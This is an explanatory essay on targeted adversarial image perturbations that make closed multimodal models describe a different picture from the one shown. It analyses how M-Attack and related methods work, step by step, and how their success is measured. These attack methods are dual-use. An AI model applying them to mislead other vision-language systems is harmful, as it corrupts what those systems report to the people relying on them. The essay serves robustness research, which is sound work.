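# Do adversarial perturbations that fool closed multimodal models work through humanlike features?

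## The question and the concepts needed to judge it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong output. Early studies, around 2014, examined networks that sort pictures into fixed classes. Researchers later applied the idea to multimodal large language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Many of these models are closed, meaning that customers can send an image and read the reply but cannot inspect the network. Researchers have still made closed models describe a different picture from the one a person sees, using perturbations computed on freely available networks.

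In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a picture of an ostrich (the source image) so that models would take it for a picture of people riding an elephant (the target image). They changed each point of the picture by only a small, limited amount, and a person still sees an ostrich. All nineteen models whose answers the paper prints, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, reported an elephant with riders. GPT 5.4 described a group of people riding it through a shallow river. The answers differ about the water, the vegetation and a nearby platform, but none mentions an ostrich. Other cases are less clear. When the source image was a motorboat and the target image a flock of sheep, several models put the sheep inside a vehicle, and some mentioned the name Yamaha.

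The pixel changes are faint, so researchers multiply them before printing them. Nie and colleagues did this for three further pairs of images and report contours and object-like shapes from the target image. Perturbations from three older methods looked more fragmented. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced the widely copied M-Attack method, had already claimed that perturbations work on commercial models when they carry the meaning of the target image and fail when they don't.

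The question is whether the perturbations work through humanlike features, which are image properties that people also recognize and use to identify the same thing. Target details are the parts of a perturbation that resemble objects, contours or textures of the target image. An elephant's outline in the enlarged perturbation does not show that the models recognize an elephant by the same features a person would, because the outline may have nothing to do with the error.

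### Encoders and embeddings

A colour image reaches a computer as a list of numbers. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An encoder is a network that turns this list into a much shorter one, the embedding, in such a way that images with similar content get similar embeddings. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity:

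$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two lists of numbers being compared. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because the second is twice the first. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0.

Which content an encoder represents as similar depends on how it was trained. Most of the work on closed models relies on CLIP, a family of encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images from the internet and the accompanying text. Each training step processes a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ matching texts, which form $N^2$ possible pairs. Training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers that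 of the $N^2-N$ false ones. The researchers used a batch size of 32,768, so each step includes 32,768 real pairs and more than a billion false ones.

People wrote the texts, so this training favours image properties that correlate with what people write about pictures. These need not be the properties by which people recognize things, because any regularity in the pixels that helps match an image with its text lowers the training error, even if no person could notice it. A CLIP encoder may therefore place an elephant picture near the word "elephant" because of features that people use, features that no person would use, or both.

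### Surrogates, victim models and transfer

A multimodal model typically joins an image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer from the encoder's output. If a perturbation moves the embedding of an ostrich picture towards that of an elephant scene, the language model receives numbers that represent an elephant scene. Computing such a perturbation directly requires the encoder's internals, which nobody outside the company has for a closed model. Researchers therefore compute the perturbation on an open encoder, the surrogate, and send the finished image to the model under test, the victim model. Nie and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, two released by OpenAI and one trained on LAION-2B, a separate collection of captioned images. They queried the victim models only after finishing the images.

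A perturbation transfers when it succeeds on a model that was not used to make it. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as success, and merely damaging the picture might produce one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model describes one particular other picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which reports the same effect on commercial models, calls targeted transfer particularly difficult because the perturbation must convey the target's content to models that differ widely in construction. Targeted transfer is also more informative, because a model that describes riders on an elephant must have received something that distinguishes that scene from thousands of others. The attack success rate is the share of altered images for which the victim model's description is judged close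 enough to that of the target image. In Nie and colleagues' tests, it averaged 77 per cent over ten commercial models.

All this happens under a limit on the size of the change. If $x_s$ is the source image and $\delta$ the perturbation, the altered image is $x_s+\delta$ (with any value outside the permitted range cut back to it), subject to

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

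*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) defines the budget, $\varepsilon$, as the most that any single pixel value may change. The usual budget is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 6 per cent of the range. The budget does not limit how many values may change, and in practice a perturbation can change nearly all 150,528 at once.

### Two meanings of "noise"

Researchers often call these perturbations noise, a word that covers two different things. Random noise consists of values drawn by chance, without reference to any model or picture. The other kind is an ordered pattern that people cannot read, because a procedure has set each value according to its effect on a network. Both look like static, and it can be impossible to tell them apart by eye.

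A very simple detector brings out the difference. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 values of an image by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the products, and reports an elephant when the sum is high:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\in\{+1,-1\},\qquad n=150{,}528 .$$

If image values run from 0 to 1, the budget is $\varepsilon=16/255\approx 0.063$. A pattern matched to the detector raises every value whose weight is +1 and lowers every value whose weight is −1, each by the full budget. Each of the 150,528 changes then adds about 0.063 to the score, for a total increase of $\varepsilon n\approx 9{,}445$. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and the score typically moves by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\approx 24$ in either direction. Both patterns change every value by the same amount,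 but the matched pattern moves the score almost 400 times as far.

The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They consider weights of any size, with an average magnitude $m$, and obtain a change of $\varepsilon m n$. The budget stays the same when an image has more pixels, but the effect on the score grows, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

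This sum doesn't depend on what the weights look like. If the detector's weights are chosen by coin toss, the matched pattern looks like static. If they are +1 inside the outline of an elephant and −1 outside it, the matched pattern is a picture of an elephant. The score rises by 9,445 in both cases, so how strongly a pattern acts on a network doesn't indicate whether a person can read it.

Unreadable patterns can fool trained models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it erred on 1.6 per cent of ordinary examples. When they added or subtracted the matched pattern, at a budget about four times the one customary today, the error rate rose to 99 per cent. They printed the pattern and judged that a human observer would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7, though they did not test this on viewers. Another of their experiments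 shows that random noise has little in common with matched patterns. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of adversarial images. Networks trained with random noise did about as badly, at 86.2 and 90.4 per cent depending on the type of noise, whereas a network of the same kind trained on adversarial images misclassified 17.9 per cent.

The toy detector's result may carry over to real encoders, because it is an instance of a general rule. The ratio between its two scores, about 388, is the square root of 150,528, the number of input values. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than the most damaging perturbation by a factor that grows as $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this to nonlinear classifiers, provided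 that the boundary between their classes curves only slightly. For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also gives a condition under which the classifier's answer flips while the right answer stays the same: the image must lie further from the true boundary between the classes than from the classifier's own.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that trained networks are not linear between an ordinary image and its adversarial version, and that they are less linear along the adversarial direction than along random ones. It concludes that the assumption behind the 2014 explanation is false. The figures 9,445 and 24 therefore describe only the toy detector, not any real encoder. The distinction between a pattern fitted to a network and one drawn by chance still holds, since it does not require the network to be linear.

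The same arithmetic shows why a pattern fitted to one detector can transfer to another. A second detector might have weights with the same sign as the first one's at 60 per cent of the positions and the opposite sign at the rest. The pattern fitted to the first would then move the second by a fifth of 9,445, or about 1,889, far more than the 24 expected from random signs. Modest agreement between two networks is therefore enough for transfer, and the weights they agree on may have no meaning to people.

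Targeted transfer rules out random noise, because random values contain no information about elephants and so cannot explain why nineteen models describe people riding one. The perturbation could still be an ordered pattern that is meaningless to people.

### Four accounts of the effect

The target details suggest that the perturbations work through shared humanlike features. On this account, a perturbation contains properties that people also use to identify the target, and the victim models respond to them because they have learned the same properties. The M-Attack paper's claim about meaning also suggests this, as does the view of Nie and colleagues that their perturbations follow "high-level target-semantic directions". Both use "semantic" for content that leads a model to produce text about the target. A pattern can do that even if no person can read it, so the word alone does not establish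 that the features are humanlike.

A rival account is that the models share features that people do not use. These include non-robust features, which are image properties that predict the right answer in the data but that a tiny change can reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in a similar way. They argued that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation fitted to one largely fits the others. They made adversarial digits on one network and looked at the cases that both it and a second model got wrong. A simple linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the network in 84.6 per cent of these cases. A very different type of model, which responds only near particular stored points, did so in 54.3 per cent. There are nine wrong digits to choose from, so even the lower figure is well above chance.

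However, all of those models had learned from the same collection of digits, so transfer may occur only because the surrogate and victim models share encoders or training data. If so, it would not extend to models without that overlap. Nie and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. Using 1,000 captioned images, they measured how similarly two CLIP surrogates and two open victim models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5, arrange the same images internally. They found marked similarity across the later stages of processing, and in some pairings it was greater before the final stage than at it. They caution that such similarity does not by itself establish that a perturbation will transfer. The measurement requires access to a model's internal values, so outsiders cannot repeat it on the closed models.

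The remaining account is that the target details may be a by-product of the optimization. In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that networks classified with high confidence although people could not recognize anything in them. Many of these images had rich geometric structure. Goodfellow and colleagues caused the same kind of error by taking a single computed step from random static towards the desired class, which worked in 75.3 per cent of attempts on average over ten classes. They concluded that the structure came from the earlier search procedure and that the networks did not need it. Their test used small pictures and one network at a time, with no source image to preserve and no transfer to a closed model, so it shows only that visible structure can be present without contributing to the error.

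| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared humanlike features | People can name the target from the enlarged perturbation, and removing the target details ends the transfer | Perturbations transfer equally well when people recognize nothing in them |
| Shared features that people do not use | Unreadable perturbations transfer too, and much of the success survives the removal of the target details | Success rises and falls with what people can recognize |
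| Encoders or training data in common | Success is high on victim models related to the surrogate and drops on unrelated ones | Success is as high on models with unrelated encoders and data |
| Target details as a by-product | A different optimization changes the visible details without a matching change in success | Removing only the details, and nothing else, ends the transfer |

These accounts can be true together. The same pixels of a perturbation may contain both a faint elephant and a texture that people can't interpret, and both may raise the similarity to the target image. Two encoders may share both humanlike and other features because they were trained on similar captioned images. The by-product account explains why people see something in the enlargement but not why the perturbation transfers, so it is compatible with either of the two accounts that don't involve humanlike features.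 A test is informative when it separates things that normally occur together, for instance by erasing the target details while leaving the rest of the perturbation unchanged.

The answer bears on the broader claim that networks trained on human data come to share human concepts. If the perturbations work through humanlike features, even these models' errors are evidence for that claim. If they work through features that people do not use, the agreement among the models shows that they have learned the same things as one another. That would support Goodfellow and colleagues' suspicion that networks can perform well without learning the concepts that make an answer correct.

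## How the perturbations are made and why target details appear

Researchers finish each perturbation before they query any victim model, so anything a person sees in the enlargement comes from the two images, the surrogates and the search procedure. The by-product account depends on the possibility that this procedure produces recognizable objects even when no closed model is involved. If it does, an elephant's outline is weak evidence about what the closed model responds to.

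### Whole-image matching

The first methods compared whole images. AttackVLM, published in 2023, used CLIP and BLIP, another family of open image-and-text models, as surrogates. With these, AttackVLM's developers could move the altered image towards either a sentence about the target or a picture of it. The picture worked better, and later methods adopted the same principle, as *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* recounts. If $f$ is a surrogate and $x_t$ the target image, the task is

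$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x_s+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

SSA-CWA, also from 2023, has the same aim but searches differently. It uses several surrogates and looks for perturbations whose close neighbours work almost as well, since an effect that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to carry over to another network. It also varies the balance of coarse and fine patterns in the image during the search. In tests on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, it succeeded with 22 per cent of the images. AnyAttack (2024) generates perturbations with a network that was trained on a large collection of unlabelled images and then adjusted to particular datasets.

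M-Attack's developers compared perturbations optimized with cropping to ones optimized without it, which match whole images. Perturbations made without cropping brought the whole altered image closest to the whole target image on the surrogates, but they made commercial models describe the target least often. Much of the similarity probably came from patterns that affect the surrogates but have little effect on other models.

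### M-Attack, step by step

M-Attack, published in March 2025, changes what the surrogates receive. The program begins with the unaltered source image and repeats the following round, 300 times in most of the published experiments:

1. It cuts a random rectangle out of the altered image, covering between half and all of its area, and enlarges the rectangle to the full 224 by 224 pixels. It usually does the same to the target image, although leaving the target whole works nearly as well.
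2. It computes the embeddings of both crops on each surrogate.
3. It takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings on each surrogate and averages the results.
4. It works out, for every pixel value in the crop, whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise that average, and moves the value one small step in that direction.
5. It cuts back any change larger than the budget and starts again with new crops.

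Taken together, the rounds approximate a single objective:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{T_s,T_t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(T_s(x_s+\delta)\big),\,f_j\big(T_t(x_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $T_s$ is a random crop of the altered image, enlarged to full size, and $T_t$ is the same operation on the target image. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible crops, and $f_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ surrogates. The program tries one pair of crops per round and adds each round's contribution to the perturbation, without ever computing the full average.

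Step 4 uses the gradient, a list with one number per pixel value that gives the rate at which the similarity rises as that value increases. If $g$ is the gradient and $\alpha$ the size of a step, the update is

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so a value with a weak effect moves as far as one with a strong effect. For the toy detector in the previous section, the gradient is the list of weights, and repeating this update produces the matched pattern. A real encoder's gradient changes as the image changes, so the program takes many small steps instead of a single large one.

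### Patterns that survive cropping

A square crop covering half the image's area is about 158 pixels wide. Enlarging it to 224 pixels magnifies its content by a factor of about 1.4, and the crop can start anywhere within a range of 66 pixels in each direction. Over many rounds, the surrogates therefore receive the same piece of perturbation at many positions and sizes. If a pattern raises the similarity at only one position and size, one round strengthens it and the others leave it unchanged or weaken it.

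Suppose the toy detector's weights come from coin tosses, and the matched pattern shifts sideways by one pixel. Each pixel's change now lines up with an unrelated weight, so the score moves up or down by about 24 instead of rising by 9,445, which is no better than random noise. With the elephant-shaped weights, the shift matters only along the outline. If it puts 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in conflict with their weights, the score still rises by about 9,070. A program that tries many shifts will therefore keep the elephant-shaped pattern and discard the random one.

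However, broad patterns survive shifts whether or not they mean anything. If the weights follow large, irregular blotches instead of an elephant, the same calculation gives nearly the same result, so the blotches survive too. Cropping selects for patterns that are large or repeat regularly, which people can see more easily than pixel-sized static, though they may still be unable to say what the patterns show.

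*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* sets two conditions for the crops. Any two crops should overlap, so that successive rounds work on shared content, and each should contain something the other lacks, so that the rounds pick up different details. Crops that cover at least half the image almost always meet the first condition. The second, as printed, requires only that two crops together cover at least as much area as either alone, which is true of any two regions. The accompanying text makes clear that the crops are meant to differ, because the method reverts to whole-image matching if they all coincide.

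The cropping also affects where details accumulate. Every square crop that covers at least half the image contains the central 92 by 92 pixels, so the program updates the centre in every round and the corners only in some. The paper's maps show the perturbation concentrated towards the middle. The same pattern would appear with any victim model, because it results from the geometry of the crops.

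### What several encoders add

M-Attack averages over three CLIP encoders because commercial models were trained on undisclosed data and may not closely resemble any single open encoder. Its developers hypothesize that such models share some of their "semantics" and that averaging isolates the shared part.

Averaging can improve transfer even when the detectors share nothing meaningful, as an extension of the toy example shows. Four detectors are derived from one hidden pattern of +1s and −1s. Each has the hidden pattern's sign at about 72 per cent of the positions and, independently of the others, the opposite sign at the rest. Any two detectors then agree at 60 per cent of the positions, as in the earlier example, and a perturbation fitted to one raises another's score by 1,889. A perturbation that follows the majority of three detectors at each position raises the fourth's score by about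 2,645. This 40 per cent improvement occurs because averaging brings the perturbation closer to the hidden pattern, whether that pattern depicts an elephant or is random noise.

The surrogates also affect what the perturbation looks like. Most are vision transformers, which divide an image into a fixed grid of square patches and process each patch as a unit. A 224-pixel image is divided into 49 patches by an encoder with 32-pixel patches, and into 196 by one with 16-pixel patches. When M-Attack's developers made perturbations on single encoders, small patches gave finer details and large ones preserved more of the overall structure. The visible details therefore depend partly on how the surrogate divides the image, which is unrelated to the target or the victim model.

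### Gradients that hardly agree

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in M-Attack, the gradients of two successive rounds have a cosine similarity close to zero in the region that both crops cover. This means the gradients are nearly orthogonal, so a step along one makes almost no progress along the other. If successive crops all pushed the perturbation towards the same elephant, their gradients should be similar where the crops overlap.

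When they kept the target crop fixed and varied only the crop of the altered image, the similarity between gradients dropped below 0.1 once the two crops shared less than 80 per cent of the area they covered together. They attribute this to two causes. First, a shift of even a fraction of a pixel changes which pixels fall into which patch of a vision transformer, and the change spreads across the image because these networks exchange information between patches. Second, the gradients consist of isolated spikes, so two similar patterns that are a few pixels apart hardly match. ResNet-50, an older kind of network without a patch grid, gave consistent gradients when the crops overlapped strongly.

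The other cause is the cropping of the target image, which changes the target embedding. The target may be a crop dominated by the elephant's head in one round and a crop that is mostly river in the next.

Zhao and colleagues' improved method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops before each update. They write the gradient from a crop $T$ as

$$g_T=\mu+\xi_T ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average gradient over all possible crops and $\xi_T$, the residual, is whatever is peculiar to this one. Averaging preserves $\mu$, while the residuals partly cancel. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of a residual, $K$ the number of crops and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the residuals of two crops, the remaining variance satisfies

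$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\right)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

With ten crops and uncorrelated residuals, the bound is $\sigma^2/10=0.1\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.05, it is $0.1\sigma^2+0.9\times0.05\,\sigma^2=0.145\sigma^2$. This slight correlation raises the bound by almost half, and as the number of crops $K$ grows, the bound approaches $0.05\sigma^2$ instead of zero.

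Zhao and colleagues define $\bar\rho$ on the residuals, after subtracting the crops' common direction $\mu$, so it is misleading to describe the correlation term, as they do, as what remains when crops share a common direction. If the program draws the crops independently, the cross terms in the variance average to zero, so the variance is exactly $\sigma^2/K$. The proof also assumes that the correlation between two residuals does not depend on their size.

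Near-orthogonal gradients may seem to show that the crops have nothing in common. The model permits another reading. With uncorrelated residuals, the expected cosine similarity between two single-crop gradients is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the squared length of the shared part is $\sigma^2/40$, the expected similarity is about 0.02, which would look like zero on a graph. Averaging ten crops cuts the residual variance to a tenth and raises the expected similarity to 0.2. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.2 for M-Attack-V2, but the agreement is only suggestive because they also changed how the target image was treated.

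A shared part of this size would also explain why M-Attack works despite such erratic gradients. As the gradients are added up, the shared part grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the uncorrelated residuals grow only with its square root. After 300 rounds, the total shared part would be nearly three times as large as the total residual. This estimate ignores the sign function and the perturbation budget, both of which distort the sum.

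Zhao and colleagues call the averaged component $\mu$ semantically consistent, but the equations don't require it to be. It contains every change that raises the surrogates' similarity score in most crops. These changes could include the curve of a trunk, a faint colour cast over the whole picture, or a repeating texture that no person associates with elephants but that happened to accompany elephant captions in the training data. Averaging removes changes that depend on a crop's position, but it cannot separate features that people use from features they don't if both survive cropping.

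M-Attack-V2 also alters the target image only mildly, instead of cropping it aggressively, and adds a few similar pictures as further targets. It keeps a running average of earlier gradients, so it averages across rounds as well as crops. With a somewhat different set of surrogates, these changes raised success on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 40 to 60 per cent. Adding the pictures probably favours features that several elephant scenes share over those particular to one photograph. But Zhao and colleagues selected the pictures by their CLIP embeddings, so their similarity is as measured by CLIP.

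A vision transformer produces one embedding for the whole image and a list of numbers for each patch. M-Attack compares only the embeddings of whole crops, whereas FOA-Attack also compares the patch lists of the altered image with those of the target. This should reward local content, such as skin texture or the edge of an ear, even where it contributes little to the whole-image embedding. More visible target detail would therefore be unsurprising, whatever the victim model responds to.

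### Recognizable pictures from encoders alone

One part of the by-product account can be tested directly by running a similar optimization with only the encoders and checking whether recognizable content appears.

Researchers have long made pictures this way to study networks. In feature visualization, they start from a blank or random image and change it until a chosen part of a network responds strongly. The resulting picture suggests what that part responds to. According to *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024), such pictures progress from edges through textures and simple patterns to parts of objects and whole objects.

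Fort and Lakshminarayanan mainly wanted to build a classifier that resists adversarial perturbations, but they also optimized images on CLIP towards the text "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". They added the parts of their method one at a time. Changing the pixels directly gave a picture that looked like noise. Adding random noise during the optimization brought out a little structure. When they also shifted the image at random, the shapes of Cambridge buildings became visible. Finally, they built the picture from layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, which produced a recognizable scene.

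M-Attack's crops also shift the image randomly, and they change its scale. In the Cambridge experiment, random shifting brought out buildings without any victim model. Neither the shifts nor the layers of different resolution contain information about Cambridge, so the shapes must come from what CLIP encodes. However, the sequence is only one example, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan judged the pictures by eye. They also added the shifts on top of the noise, so the separate effect of the shifts is unknown.

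In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed the technique further with three CLIP encoders and got similar results. Optimizing the pixels directly produced unreadable patterns. Shifts, noise and averaging over the encoders added some structure, but the picture was not coherent until they added layers of different resolutions. M-Attack has no such layers, so this comparison suggests that its crops and multiple encoders should produce fragments of objects rather than complete scenes, which is roughly what "target details" means.

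Their experiment with images as targets is even closer to M-Attack. They reduced a picture from 150,528 pixel values to an embedding of 512 numbers, then optimized a new picture to match that embedding. The reconstructions recovered the main objects, the layout and the colours, but the fine details varied between runs. M-Attack also represents its target image as embeddings. The target details in a perturbation may therefore be a faint, partial reconstruction of the target from the information kept in the surrogates' embeddings.

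Fort and Whitaker also explain that the embedding alone does not determine what the picture looks like, because a great many images, some natural scenes and others apparent noise, share almost the same embedding. An optimization can match the target embedding almost perfectly with either kind. The constraints the researchers impose, such as shifts and layers, determine which kind it finds.

The comparison is limited because the pictures made from encoders alone usually start from plain grey and can use the full range of pixel values. M-Attack can change each pixel by only about 6 per cent of that range, and it starts from a photograph that already contains an ostrich. The experiments with encoders alone show what shifts and several encoders can produce when the changes can be large, but a tight limit might favour different patterns. Fort and Whitaker also found that some CLIP encoders were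 particularly bad at producing pictures, for no obvious reason. They did not examine whether perturbations made on those encoders transfer as well as others do.

### Recognition by another model

Researchers sometimes test whether such a picture has real content by checking whether a second model recognizes it. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied Fort and Whitaker's technique to Gemma 3, an open multimodal model from Google. They recorded the model's internal response to a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer, then optimized a grey image until it produced a similar response at that layer. They then asked GPT-5 to guess in one word what the picture showed. With a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals and activities and 70 per cent of the seasons, even when the pictures were optimized using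 the first layer. Without hints, it reliably recognized only the animals.

Wybitul and colleagues reason that patterns which exploit the quirks of one model transfer poorly, so recognition by an independent model is evidence of genuine visual content. Such recognition is evidence against a quirk of a single model, but both models could still share features that people do not use, which is one of the four accounts. GPT-5's answers therefore show that the pictures transfer, but not that people would recognize them. Wybitul and colleagues call recognizability by humans a stronger requirement than transfer, and report that their method meets it for many concepts but not reliably.

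They add that a failure to produce a recognizable picture proves little, since the optimization may have gone wrong. Their constraints may even hide real correspondences between words and unnatural-looking images. Similarly, if an M-Attack perturbation looks like static, the surrogate may still encode the target well.

### Readable perturbations in a fragile classifier

If optimization draws readable pictures from a network, the network may rely on the features people see in them, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a similar idea, the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which says that if the perturbations that fool a model typically look meaningful to people, the model will also withstand small perturbations. They trained a classifier on several resolutions of each image together and combined the predictions of its intermediate layers. Strong attacks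 on it turned a pear into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain. They reported that their best version not trained on adversarial images correctly classified about 72 per cent of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier from the published code and attacked it more carefully. Its random changes to every input and its way of combining predictions had weakened the earlier attacks. When the researchers averaged over the randomness and optimized against a simpler way of combining predictions, accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.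 These figures come from 100 test images and a corrected version of the paper, because a bug in the original had allowed changes larger than the size limit.

Some of the perturbations that broke the classifier were readable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, and others were not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust models often have interpretable gradients, but that a model can have interpretable gradients without being robust. Recognizable target details are therefore not enough to show that a model relies on humanlike features, because a network can produce recognizable shapes under optimization and still change its answer after changes too small for a person to notice. The tests used small images and attacks with full access to the network, so they are not direct evidence about transfer to closed models.

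### Where the by-product account stands

The account makes one claim about where the target details come from and another about their effect. The first has good support, because optimization under shifts produces recognizable content using CLIP alone, so the details can be explained without a victim model. They show that CLIP, the surrogate, encodes shapes and layouts that people can recognize, which is modest evidence that it has humanlike features. The only evidence about GPT 5.4 or Claude is that the altered image also works on them.

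A faint elephant may result from the search procedure and still be what the victim model responds to, so it does not follow that such details do nothing to cause the error. M-Attack's results could suggest that they contribute, because cropping increased both the visible content and the success rate. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report a similar combination. Pictures they made with layers of different resolutions looked natural, and images they altered with the same technique also fooled GPT-4, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3, which identified a turtle as a cannon.

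We would also expect both observations if the search constraints had two separate effects. Shifts and changes of scale remove patterns that depend on the exact alignment of one surrogate's patches, which should help transfer. They also remove pixel-sized static, which makes the rest of the perturbation easier to see. Visible details and transfer would then increase together even if the victim model responded only to an unreadable texture that survives cropping just as well as the details do. The toy detector with blotches for weights behaves this way.

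A measurement that Fort and Lakshminarayanan made on ordinary perturbations could help distinguish between these possibilities. They altered small pictures so that a network's final layer gave a chosen wrong class, then trained a simple classifier on the output of each earlier layer to find out what that layer still represented. The wrong class became probable only in the very last layers, while the earlier ones continued to represent the original object. A perturbation that made the network classify a dog as a car, for example, evidently did not work by adding wheels and doors that the middle layers could detect. Repeating the measurement on M-Attack's images, with an open victim model, would show whether the model's earlier layers represent the visible trunk and ears as parts of an elephant.

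## How to tell whether a perturbation transferred

A closed model returns only text, so researchers must decide from a sentence or two whether a perturbation has transferred. The answer may describe the target image in full, name one object from it, mention a related theme, or mix details of the target and source images. Success rates depend heavily on which of these answers count as transfer.

### Two measures

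The more common measure uses a language model as a judge. The victim model describes the altered image and, separately, the target image. The judge sees only the two descriptions and rates how similar they are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th of $N$ images and $\tau$ the threshold for success, the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{s_i>\tau\},$$

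where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

The other measure is the keyword matching rate, which *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduced along with M-Attack. People label each target image with a few keywords. A language model then checks the victim model's answer for these keywords, accepting close equivalents such as "chew" for "bite". To pass, an answer must match at least a quarter of the keywords at the loosest level, half at the middle level, and all of them at the strictest.

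One target image shows a child eating cake and has the keywords "kid, eating, cake". An answer that describes a child playing in a park matches one of the three keywords, for a score of 0.33, and passes only the loosest level. An answer about a cake in a shop window gets the same score, although the two answers have nothing in common. "A boy eating a sandwich" matches two keywords and passes the middle level as well. The number of matches needed to pass each level depends on how many keywords the image has, so if it has only one, any match passes all three levels.

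The two measures can give different results for the same image. On GPT-4o, 95 of M-Attack's 100 altered images passed the similarity test at a threshold of 0.3, but only 82 reached the loosest keyword level. At least 13 images therefore passed the similarity test with answers that matched fewer than a quarter of the keywords. For example, an answer about a table set for a birthday party would match none of the three keywords above, but a judge might reasonably find it related to a child eating cake.

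Some matches occur by chance, because words such as "person" or "water" suit many pictures. The main results tables for M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 don't include unaltered images, so they don't show how often this happens. AttackVLM, the early whole-image method, provides a rough substitute because it hardly ever transfers to these models. In M-Attack's tests, at most 2 per cent of AttackVLM's images passed the similarity test, while 4 to 9 per cent reached the loosest keyword level. In the newer tests by Zhao and colleagues, the figures for their three main victim models were at most 3 per cent and 13 to 17 per cent. A loose keyword match is therefore weak evidence in any single case, whereas a similarity score above 0.3 rarely occurs by chance.

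### How the threshold shapes the headline

M-Attack's headline success rates, measured on 100 images at a threshold of 0.3, are 95 per cent on GPT-4o, 78 per cent on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models' answers matched every keyword for only 13, 11 and 3 per cent of the images, respectively.

The developers also tested 1,000 images and reported the success rate at each of seven thresholds. The difference between the rates at two neighbouring thresholds is the share of scores that fell between them. The descriptions in the table paraphrase the judge's instructions.

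| Similarity score | Meaning according to the instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Different subjects | 13.2% | 23.7% | 80.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Same general theme, different descriptions | 25.4% | 31.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | Same subject, different perspective or missing details | 21.5% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Same subject and core meaning | 16.5% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
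| 0.8 to 0.9 | Same subject, highly related descriptions | 17.8% | 12.8% | 1.2% |
| Above 0.9 | Nearly the same meaning | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

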